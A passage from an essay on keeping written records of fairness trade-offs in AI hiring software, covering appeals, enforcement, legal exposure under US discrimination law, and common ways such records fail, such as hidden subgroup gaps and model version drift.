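The entry for Y does well on relevance because even an applicant who dislikes the argument about fixed places can see that it concerns finding suitable people. An entry that said "Group B's employers bring in little revenue" would fail on relevance.

It does worse on publicity, because the entry goes to employers but not to applicants. Publishing the entry would fix that. The appeal is also too narrow, because a human review may help one applicant but can't reopen the decision to sell Y. The developer should add a sixth trigger, such as ten successful appeals with the same cause.

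Enforcement is the weakest part. The head of hiring products works for the company that profits from Y, and the applicants' panel has no power over sales. A contract could let an outside auditor suspend the approval if the company skips the yearly test. In the EU, regulators will be able to demand the record once Article 9 applies. The amended Act also lets public bodies that enforce equality law obtain documents through those regulators.

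The comparison with insurance is limited because a member who is refused an expensive drug at least shares in the lower premiums, while a rejected applicant gets nothing from the employer's savings and never chose the software. Van Lier and colleagues draw on a related distinction between whether people accept a technology and whether its risks are acceptable, since people may accept it only because they lack information or an alternative. Appeal and enforcement therefore matter even more in hiring than in insurance.

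### Whether to put it in writing

A company's lawyers may object that the entry would help claimants. It records that Y misses 30% of suitable people in group B and that the developer had a model that missed 20%. American claimants can demand internal documents, and finding a less discriminatory alternative is usually the hardest part of their case. Juries may also dislike candour. In an experiment that the economist W. Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors tended to punish a company more heavily when it had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives at risk.

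That evidence carries less weight here, because Title VII allows punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. Keeping no record also does little to defend against a disparate impact claim, since the claimant need not prove that anyone knew about the gap. A record does become dangerous if it shows that the company kept a bias it could easily have removed. A developer that still sells X after finding Y should worry about its record, and should address the problem by no longer selling X.

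Keeping quiet about the gap harms other people, because an employer that doesn't know about it has no reason to offer a work test. If 50 employers each have 2,000 applicants like those in the example, Y wrongly rejects 3,000 people in group B in a single round of hiring, and none of the employers will know to look for them.

Some companies run their bias tests through lawyers to keep the results confidential. In the United States this can protect legal advice, but generally not the underlying facts, and it keeps the results from staff and customers who could act on them. It is better to file the lawyers' opinions separately and share the test figures, the reasons for the decision and the conditions for reopening it. For tools that make decisions about people, the case for keeping a written record is much stronger than the case against.

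### How records go wrong

**An average can hide a problem in a small group.** Suppose 40 of the 200 suitable people in group B have foreign qualifications, and Y misses 32 of them. It then misses only 28 of the other 160, or 17.5%, a lower rate than for group A. The whole gap comes from misreading foreign qualifications, which the developer might fix without changing the rest of the model. The warning sign is a single figure for each group with no breakdown or sample sizes.

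**Nobody tested the trade-off.** The record contains the claim that a smaller gap would reduce accuracy, but no figures for another model. The developer of X could have made that claim in good faith, and Y would have proved it wrong.

A developer entering a new market may copy the entry from an old one, so the figures describe the wrong market. Signs of this include identical percentages in two countries or a legal approval with no local test behind it.

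**The model may change after the decision is recorded.** Many hiring tools run on another company's language model, which may change with little notice. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank on questions to help developers of such tools gather evidence for the AI Act. They suggest version control, tests after each change, and automatic alerts when a fairness measure passes a set threshold. They also warn that the tool's developer is legally responsible for compliance but may receive only general information about the underlying model. A record entry that names a product but not its version is also too general. Punzi and colleagues have not yet evaluated their questions in real use, and job applicants did not help write them.

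A condition such as "reopen if the false negative rate rises" can never be triggered if nobody tests rejected applicants, because the rate can't be measured. The record will list a threshold but no data source or person who checks it. A related trick is to raise the threshold after an alarm, which only a dated history of changes will reveal.

**Nobody reviews the acceptance.** Google's block on gorilla labels began as a temporary measure and was still in place eight years later. A decision can also become outdated when the product stays the same. Van Lier and colleagues give the example of playground equipment that now burns children because summers have become hotter. Signs of a neglected review include a review date that has passed without a signature and a renewal that repeats last year's figures. Letting approval expire automatically helps, because the company then has to renew it to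 keep selling the model.
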